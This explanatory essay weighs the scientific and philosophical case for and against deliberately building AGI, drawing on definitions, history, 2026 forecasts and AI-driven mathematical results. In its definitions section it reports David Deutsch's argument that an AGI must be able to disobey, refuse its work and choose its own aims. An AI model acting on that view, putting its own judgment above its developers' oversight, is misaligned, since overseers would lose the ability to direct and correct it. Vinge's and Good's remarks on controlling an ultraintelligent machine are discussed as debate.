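# Should artificial general intelligence be built deliberately? The case from science and philosophy, and the case against

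## What it means to pursue AGI deliberately

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or predicting how a protein folds. Several of the largest AI companies openly aim to build AGI. One argument for building it is that a machine that reasoned as well as the best scientists and philosophers, and that its owners could copy thousands of times, might answer questions that people cannot, or find answers much sooner than people would. Critics reply that the attempt could end in catastrophe, or that narrower systems could provide most of the same knowledge. Pursuing AGI deliberately means choosing it as a goal and funding work toward it. AGI could also arrive as a by-product of other work, so declining to pursue it would not guarantee that it never gets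 built.

A few other terms come up throughout the debate. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive domains. Tool AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks, such as predicting protein shapes, and does not pursue goals of its own in the world. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal, such as running an online shop for a year without detailed instructions. Either can be highly capable or not. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend. Developers may intend something different from the rest of humanity, so a system could obey its developers in everything and still harm everyone else.

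### Why definitions of AGI differ

"Most or all cognitive tasks" leaves a lot open, and people who fill the gap differently end up arguing about different machines.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* uses a similar threshold, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and distinguishes it from the later date when AI actually does even half of them. Economic definitions are attractive because jobs are easier to count than thoughts, but they give no special weight to discovery. Physics and philosophy make up a tiny share of paid work, so a system could meet the Charter's definition without contributing anything to either.

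Cognitive definitions compare the machine with a human mind instead. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical analysis of ability tests. It then gives AI systems the same kinds of tests that people take. The systems of 2025 did well on tests that drew on stored knowledge but very badly at forming long-term memories.

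Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a test with no fixed list of tasks. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he proposed that a system counts as an AGI once it matches people on a wide range of tasks and nobody, even with effort, can find a cognitive task on which it still falls short. He has since distinguished two levels of AGI, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. The difference matters a good deal for the argument from knowledge, because most people have never solved an open problem in physics, and machines that only matched them might not either, except by working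 faster and in greater numbers.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects both approaches in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), where he argues that an AGI is a person. He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and criticizing the guesses. Nobody can describe a good new explanation in advance, so a program that creates them cannot work toward a fixed target and has to choose and revise its own aims. Programmers improve a chess engine by confining its attention to moves that lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could instead play for the most interesting position or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that an AGI must be able to disobey, that no predetermined test can guide its construction, and that it should have the rights people have.

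If Deutsch is right, an AGI built to work on our questions may have other interests, and forcing it to do our work would be slavery. He also shares Turing's supposition that people will know an AGI when they see one, which is of little practical help to anyone trying to decide whether a given system is an AGI.

More evidence about what AI systems can do may not end the disagreement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted prominent definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then asked which would support the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many tasks. Definitions based on task performance did, but those based on a human ability profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.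 Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may be out of date. The broader observation that the answer depends on the definition holds up better. OpenAI, for example, has used both the Charter's wording and "generally smarter than humans", from *Our vision for the future of AGI*, and a system could meet one description without meeting the other.

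### How AGI became a goal

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the first well-known test of the idea, an imitation game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He granted that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person, but held that this objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well. A year later, in the lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) spoke of "the attempt to make a thinking machine".

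The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, roughly what people now call superintelligence. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention" people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

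The conclusion does not follow as easily as the prose suggests. A machine that can design a better successor may find each further improvement harder than the one before, or run out of chips to test its ideas on. Astral Codex Ten calls the speed of this feedback one of the biggest blank spots in its forecast: progress could fizzle for lack of computing power or it could shoot upward. Then there is the proviso about docility, which Good left mostly unexamined. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge went after it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. (Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.)

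For decades, few researchers tried to build general intelligence. Legg helped popularize the name "artificial general intelligence" after suggesting it to an author who needed a book title, as he recalled in ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). The prevailing belief at the time was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it came at all. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence.

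When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it set out to determine how AI could best serve humanity, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to trying to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others do so. OpenAI also worried in the Charter that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions.

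### Three decisions

Whether to build AGI, when to build it, and what kind of project should build it are separate questions. People often defend an answer to one with an argument that applies to another.

*On Artificial General Intelligence* is about whether to build AGI. It responds to a philanthropic fund's prize contest for arguments about the timing and effects of AGI, and objects that questions about arrival dates make AGI sound like an asteroid strike, when people will have to choose to create it. One commenter replied that humanity could in principle decline, but that no single funder or laboratory can decline on everyone's behalf while the incentives to build remain so large. Vinge went further and denied that there is a decision to make. He argued that any advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

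Good's argument is about timing. He wants the machine built early, which presupposes that it will be controllable whenever it comes. Somebody who wants AGI built eventually can still think the current schedule is reckless. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 survey of new forecasts, Zvi wrote that he had seen no plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, and he asked for more time. Complaints about racing are mostly about timing too. Racing means developing AGI under competition that rewards whoever is first and makes cautious developers lose time, and one can oppose that without opposing AGI.

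Projects to build AGI also differ in who runs them, such as a company or a group of governments, and in whether they keep the results closed or share them with everybody. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, presents the main choice as one between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding that power in a decentralized way, and prefers the latter. Deutsch thinks how an AGI is made matters more than who owns it. He compares making one to raising a child, and thinks a project that built an AGI unable to choose its own path would be both immoral and dangerous. The kind of project can also affect whether someone thinks AGI should be built, since a person who would welcome it from a careful international effort might prefer no AGI to one built by a company in a hurry.

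### Benefit from use and benefit from building

AGI could add to knowledge in two ways. First, people could use it to work on open questions. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes Hassabis's example of a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity. Second, people could learn about minds by building one. Good expected some of this, because he thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. So his paper offers a theory of how the brain works, which revises the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons form working assemblies.

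The distinction affects how much advocates of AGI have to prove. The benefits of building AGI do not depend on finishing it, because a project that fell short or was stopped on purpose could still teach its builders something about thought. The benefits of using it come only with a working system, along with any dangers that system brings. But Good's expectation seems less likely to hold than it did in 1965, because developers now train very large neural networks on data instead of working from a theory of the mind. They could conceivably build an AGI while understanding minds little better than before.

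### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that write software, carry out long tasks on their own and help develop other AI systems. AI has also solved some open problems in mathematics. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI is already here. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* reports that Legg called that claim premature in September. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* summarizes an April interview in which Hassabis had listed what he thought was missing: models do not keep learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still make basic errors in reasoning.

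Forecasts of AGI's arrival have nonetheless moved closer. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could still be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he thought it could arrive within two to three, according to Tom's Guide. Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 in 2024, and in September 2026 he was still comfortable with that figure for minimal AGI, CNA reported.

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is a report in which METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as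 fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. In the group's most aggressive model, a speedup that large by now had less than a 4% chance.

That is a lot to conclude from one report about one company, with plausible speedups ranging from 1.3 to 3 times. The group had also revised its forecast in the opposite direction in December 2025, when it moved its dates about three years later and put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Zvi agrees with the direction of the new update but still puts the chance of the automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing before METR's report, expected no AGI this decade. Lifland and colleagues' own forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they want one.

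### The main positions

People who want to build AGI to advance knowledge argue that the open questions of science and philosophy are important enough, and hard enough for humans to answer, to justify building it deliberately. They disagree about how soon this should happen.

Opponents of racing to build AGI object to pursuing it under competition, before anyone knows how to align it, when a mistake could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They mostly do not dispute the value of the scientific and philosophical answers it might produce. Some would accept a slower project, and some want a ban.

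A third group would get the discoveries from narrower systems. *On Artificial General Intelligence* argues for this using the examples of protein folding and cancer screening, where developers can define success exactly and train for it, as they cannot for "all cognitive tasks". A commenter replied that OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, only to predict the next word, yet it could also translate, check spelling and play chess.

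## The case for building AGI to do science

People who want AGI for the sake of science argue that it would ease a shortage of researchers able to work on the hardest problems in each field. These researchers take decades to train and can each work on only a few things, whereas an equally able machine could be run in many copies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long described his plan as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. Under that plan, money spent on AGI would also support research on cancer, fusion and the foundations of physics, because the same machine would work on all of them.

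In an interview that CMSWire published, Hassabis called learning almost a defining feature of AGI and said that "general" means being able to learn new knowledge in any domain. He thought that combining language models with evolutionary search, as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does, might lead to real discoveries, but acknowledged that existing methods might not be enough.

Hassabis also proposed a test in an interview in Bangalore on February 17, 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the system succeeded, Hassabis would consider it AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

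The test is hard but reasonable, because the pieces of the theory existed by 1911 and nobody had yet put them together. Physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had argued that gravity should bend light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces for reasons unrelated to gravity. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts, so a system that found the right theory could check it without a new experiment.

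The test would be hard to run fairly. The writing that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers train on today, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. The testers also know the answer. If they ask for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, they supply a question that was part of Einstein's achievement to choose.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

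Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most detailed version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he defines partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

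Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little because data and social obstacles set the pace. He instead borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

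How much AGI would speed up science depends on what the work requires besides intelligence. In biology, Amodei argues, progress is limited by data that is often noisy or measures the wrong thing, by the time experiments take, since cells need days to grow, and by the complexity of living systems, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing one part. Human constraints come later, mainly the rules and paperwork around clinical trials. No amount of intelligence can change physical laws, but Amodei expects the other limits to loosen over time because a clever enough researcher finds ways around them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment.

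He concludes that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He hopes the benefits will include the defeat of most diseases and much longer lives.

Amodei bases this forecast on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living systems or intervene in them, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, partly because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so a lack of money was not holding discoveries back. Most of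 the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

These facts have other explanations too. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which would also produce repeated success. The delay over CRISPR looks like a failure of insight partly because everyone now knows which bacterial oddity mattered. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had thousands of oddities to choose from, and would have needed experiments to find out which ones were important. Amodei himself calls the tenfold figure a guess.

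### How much faster thinking would help

The gain from faster thinking depends heavily on the other limits. Suppose a research programme takes ten years, with three spent on thinking and seven on trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the programme to seven years, making it 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

More generally, if thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

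1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* at 0.3, thinking ten times faster gives an overall speedup of 1.37, and infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to about 1.43. Mathematics is different because thinking is nearly all of the work. If *p* is 0.99, thinking ten times faster gives an overall speedup of about 9.2, and the maximum is 100.

Given the biological shares, Amodei's tenfold acceleration cannot come from faster thinking alone. Even if thinking took no time, the seven years of trials would have to shrink to one. He argues that they could shrink a good deal. Trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to detect an effect that small. A drug that works very well needs a much smaller one. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against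 COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. So the forecast assumes that AI will often find treatments with large effects, which is a stronger claim than that it will think quickly.

The other way around the limit is to run many programmes side by side. Each still takes as long, but ten programmes produce ten times the results, provided somebody builds the laboratories and recruits the patients. However many are running, each experiment takes a minimum amount of time, and some have to wait for the results of others. This is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year.

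### Why advocates want a general system

The same arithmetic supports building a general system. If an AI tool speeds up only data analysis, and analysis takes a tenth of a biologist's time, the biologist can work at most about 1.11 times as fast. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods when the old ones fail. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means a tool that only analyzes data.

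Generality could also help with problems that cross fields. Einstein needed geometry that most physicists had never studied. Amodei thinks hundreds of discoveries could be made by connecting facts already in the literature, but nobody can read more than a small fraction of it. A system that had learned all the sciences would at least have the relevant facts in one place.

AGI might also be able to choose good research questions. Much of a great scientist's skill is seeing which problem is both important and ready to be solved, which takes a sense of the whole field and neighbouring ones. This may be the strongest reason to want AGI rather than a collection of excellent tools, but it is also the reason with the least evidence.

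Developers can also run thousands of copies of a trained model at once, have each group try a different approach, and pass what one group learns to the others. A narrow system can run in parallel too, but only on the kind of problem it was built for. Copies of a general system could move to whichever problem looked most promising that week. OpenAI used its agents this way in September 2026.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

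Mathematics is where faster thinking should help most, and AI produced more important results there in 2026 than almost anybody had predicted.

The run began on May 20, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem by finding a counterexample. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. People chose the problem but seem to have contributed little to the solution. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called the disproof the first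 result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture is false. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he found the counterexample with the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that a map made of polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map if a certain determinant, which measures how the first map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions. It is easy to check by computing the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, but the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force.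 Because Alpöge and the model worked together, the result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance proof is.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that they do. In this proof, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, growing thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

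*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did none of the mathematics, though they did a fair amount to manage the AI agents that did. The staff began on September 1, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff took that as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents over from the other problems. They also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

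A second model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer verifies every step. OpenAI estimated that the computing cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording permits this, but mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without an outside force. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that the fluid's speed can become infinite in that case too. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close by. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*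 that experts had expected that this strategy might work. Alpöge and Buckmaster relied heavily on AI and supplied a Lean version, but the proof also depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when Hindustan Times covered the proof in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) announces no prize for either result.

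The effort on Navier–Stokes was expensive, and people steered it. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that a single internal model had produced cheaply after staff gave it about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions one exception, a paper on the Riemann zeta function that departed from the usual procedure and that people edited for readability.

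The collection includes some famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Zvi counted solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

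The quality of the checking varied. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, so the rest depended on human readers. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it was given. That is a remarkable rate for open research questions, but it also means that the model usually failed or produced nothing OpenAI thought worth publishing.

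Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false, and must decide whether any assignment satisfies all of them. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible assignments. The hypothesis holds that no method can avoid exponential growth in running time in the worst case, though some might reduce its rate. The new algorithms avoid it because the exponent in their running time becomes a vanishing fraction of *n* as *n* grows. They are still far too slow to settle whether P equals NP.

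The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published a Lean proof with its result and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. By the end of the month, researchers in Bochum had built on the refutation in work relevant to cryptography.

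**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they can be. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

Nobody could read that, so people had to find other ways to check that every step follows and that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis, not an easier statement that resembles it. For the first check, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that independently written checking programs accepted the proof. The second check addressed a real risk, since experts had recently found problems of this sort in some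 of OpenAI's Lean proofs, CzechCrunch reports. Lean users took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that number theorists had already vetted, and used two separate tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved. The statements matched, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

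The division of labour is clearer here than in most of the other cases because Alpöge described it. A version of the Riemann hypothesis that uses polynomials instead of whole numbers was proved decades ago. One proof relies on functions that have the same zero many times over. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge had a simpler setting in which two ideas combined to get around this, and he steered the work toward a similar combination for the real problem. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced the repeated zeros, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" in a letter reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Hindustan Times reports that he also conceded he was not yet expert in the parts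 Claude had worked out. The work took about six weeks.

That is strong evidence that AI can bring answers forward. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain open until 2035, and Tao had suggested in October that people working with AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Professional-grade forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. However, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had for months been circulating a draft proof of some 900 pages, written without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if it works, AI will have brought the answer forward by less than the forecasts suggested.

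An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. The last human improvement to the record for highest known rank had taken 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31, and Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that it beat the old record in days. By November the record was at least 32.

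But Quanta Magazine presented the contest as a sign of AI's limits in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. AI was much better than people at pushing this known method further, but number theorists most want to know whether ranks can grow forever, and a longer list of examples leaves that question open. The Riemann proof suggests that AI is not always limited to known methods, since that proof contained new ideas, though Alpöge supplied some of them.

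### Where the answer needs an experiment

These results all come from fields where the work is almost entirely thinking and a computer can often check the answer. They fit the bottleneck calculation well. Checking was already a noticeable part of the Navier–Stokes project. Even if the agents had found their proof instantly, translating it into Lean would have taken 17 hours.

In biology the corresponding step takes far longer. Amodei notes that cell cultures can take weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years. His example of a fast approval, the COVID vaccines, took nine months, nearly 400 times as long as the Lean translation. So we can infer little from the pace of mathematics in 2026 about how quickly AI could produce new medicines, even if the models reason equally well about both.

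Amodei's evidence from biology is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs new ones. He cites them as proof of principle because they solved problems that had resisted decades of physical modelling, but he concedes that both are narrow tools in a narrow domain. AlphaFold also had an unusual advantage, because laboratories had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment, which gave its developers data to train on and known answers to test against. Neither exists for most questions in medicine, such as what a new drug will do to the human body over ten years.

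A second reason to expect a slower pace outside mathematics is that experiments are slow and noisy tests. Developers can train a model on problems that a computer marks automatically, millions of times over, but a model that had to wait a month for each mark would learn very slowly. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the skill hardly transfers at all.

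Physics falls in between. Some of its open questions are largely mathematical, and physicists can sometimes test a new theory against existing observations, as they did with general relativity and the orbit of Mercury. Other questions can't be answered without a particle accelerator that nobody has built.

### From these results to AGI

Advocates can fairly say that general models produced the year's results. OpenAI gave one model thousands of problems instead of building a separate program for each branch of mathematics, and the results ranged across number theory, algebra and mathematical physics. The Riemann proof also supports the claim about crossing fields, since Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of two large modern research programmes. A specialist in one of them would have found the other difficult, as Alpöge did.

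But none of these models was generally agreed to be an AGI, so advocates cannot count the several answers they have already found to famous problems among the benefits of building one. The decision should depend on how much knowledge an AGI would add beyond what the models of December 2026, and modest improvements on them, can deliver. The October release suggests that this could be a good deal even in mathematics, because the model left many of the 4,000 problems unsolved. Better models of the same kind might solve those too, though, without running a laboratory or deciding what to study.

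The trend is still relevant. In six months AI went from a counterexample in geometry to the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who expects that progress to continue has reason to think that a more capable system would find more. But nearly all of the progress has been on questions that people had already posed, often decades earlier, and where the whole field agreed on what would count as an answer. Amodei's virtual biologist would have to work on problems where people have neither posed the question nor agreed on what would count as an answer.

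Hassabis and Amodei's version of the argument therefore needs what Legg calls full AGI, which can invent new scientific theories. Hassabis's 1911 test checks for roughly this ability. A system that passed it with no hint about what to look for would be much better evidence for the scientific case than one that solved another problem on the Clay Institute's list. But general relativity could be checked against Mercury's orbit. In fields without such checks, people would have to decide whether to believe the machine. They might also not understand its results, and some mathematicians already object that a proof nobody understands misses the point of their subject.

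## The case for building AGI to answer philosophical questions

Philosophers have almost no observations to check their answers against, as physicists had with Mercury's orbit. For example, no instrument would give a different reading if people lacked free will. AGI might still help in both ways distinguished earlier. People could learn what a mind is by building one, or they could ask a working AGI the questions that philosophers have failed to settle.

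### Testing a theory of mind by building it

In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Aaron Sloman (1978), a philosopher who had taken up programming, argued that people often lack an explanation without noticing. The usual explanation for why a woman went to the kitchen is that she wanted a drink and believed there was one in the fridge. This leaves out how she found the relevant belief among all her others, dealt with conflicting wants, and turned the result into particular movements. Anyone building a machine that acts on its wants has to work out all of this. Such gaps can go unnoticed in a published theory, but they soon make a program do the wrong thing or nothing at all. As Sloman wrote, "Books don't behave." He proposed judging philosophical writing by whether it could help someone design a mind, a language, a society or a world.

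In *Brainstorms*, a collection first published in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described AI programs as thought experiments checked by a computer. A philosopher imagining how perception works can leave the hardest part to an unexplained component, but a programmer has to build that component.

Dennett's best example is an old argument that psychology is impossible. To explain what people do, psychologists need representations inside the head, such as ideas, images or maps. But a map is only a map to somebody who can read it, so there must also be a reader in the head, with beliefs and goals of its own. Explaining that reader takes another reader inside the first, and so on forever. David Hume tried to avoid this regress by having ideas bring up one another by association, with nobody in charge, but Dennett thinks he failed. Programmers stop the regress by replacing the one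 clever reader with a team of less clever ones, each doing a narrower job, and then replacing each of those with a team of simpler ones still. Eventually the members only have to remember whether to answer yes or no, which a switch can do. Dennett added that this is one way to stop the regress and that brains may use another.

AI researchers also ran into a problem that philosophers had mostly missed. When a waiter carries a tray across a room, he knows without checking that the cup on it moves too and that the walls stay the same colour. A program that stores its beliefs as a list of sentences, and works out by deduction which ones each action has changed, soon has too much to check. Dennett calls this the frame problem and thinks it may force a radical revision of what philosophers mean by belief and reasoning.

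Building things did teach philosophers something, but it is less clear that this justifies building an AGI, since programs of the 1970s were enough for both of these lessons. Dennett even called the hardware "almost gratuitous", because anyone who has followed the design already knows what it will do. In *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981), the computer scientist John McCarthy thought that merely taking seriously the project of making computers behave intelligently was transforming philosophy, whatever the research had produced. Sloman agreed that running a program is unnecessary in principle, but thought that programmers rarely have enough imagination to foresee what a complicated one will do.

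A better reason to go all the way comes from Dennett's own list of ways the method can go wrong. A programmer may design one part of a mind, such as a parser for sentences, in a way that could never fit together with the other parts. Or the program may work in a toy world and have no way of growing beyond it. A complete system that coped with the real world would rule out both mistakes, and nothing less would do so with certainty. (Dennett himself came to prefer that people build intelligent tools and leave artificial colleagues alone.)

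He also warned against mistaking what one's own design needs for what any mind needs, and Sloman's book contains what now looks like an example. Sloman thought that early work on computer vision had vindicated Immanuel Kant, who held that experience is impossible without prior knowledge. The vision programs of the time needed a great deal of specific knowledge about shapes and scenes to interpret a picture. Later neural networks learned to recognize objects mostly from millions of examples, with far less built in. In notes added to the book decades later, Sloman replies that the successes of such networks do not extend beyond their data. He does not think that statistics can explain how children of five or six come to see that if these cups match those saucers one for one, and the saucers match the spoons, then the cups *must* match the spoons.

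### Whether the philosophy has to come first

David Deutsch argued that progress in philosophy has to come before AGI. In *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he reasoned that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that the laws of physics require a physical object, such as a brain, to do. Yet he thought that the field had made no progress in sixty years, and he blamed a gap in philosophy. Nobody knows how people create new explanations, so nobody knows what a program would have to do to create them. He guessed that a single idea might be missing, because people differ so little genetically from chimpanzees, which lack this ability.

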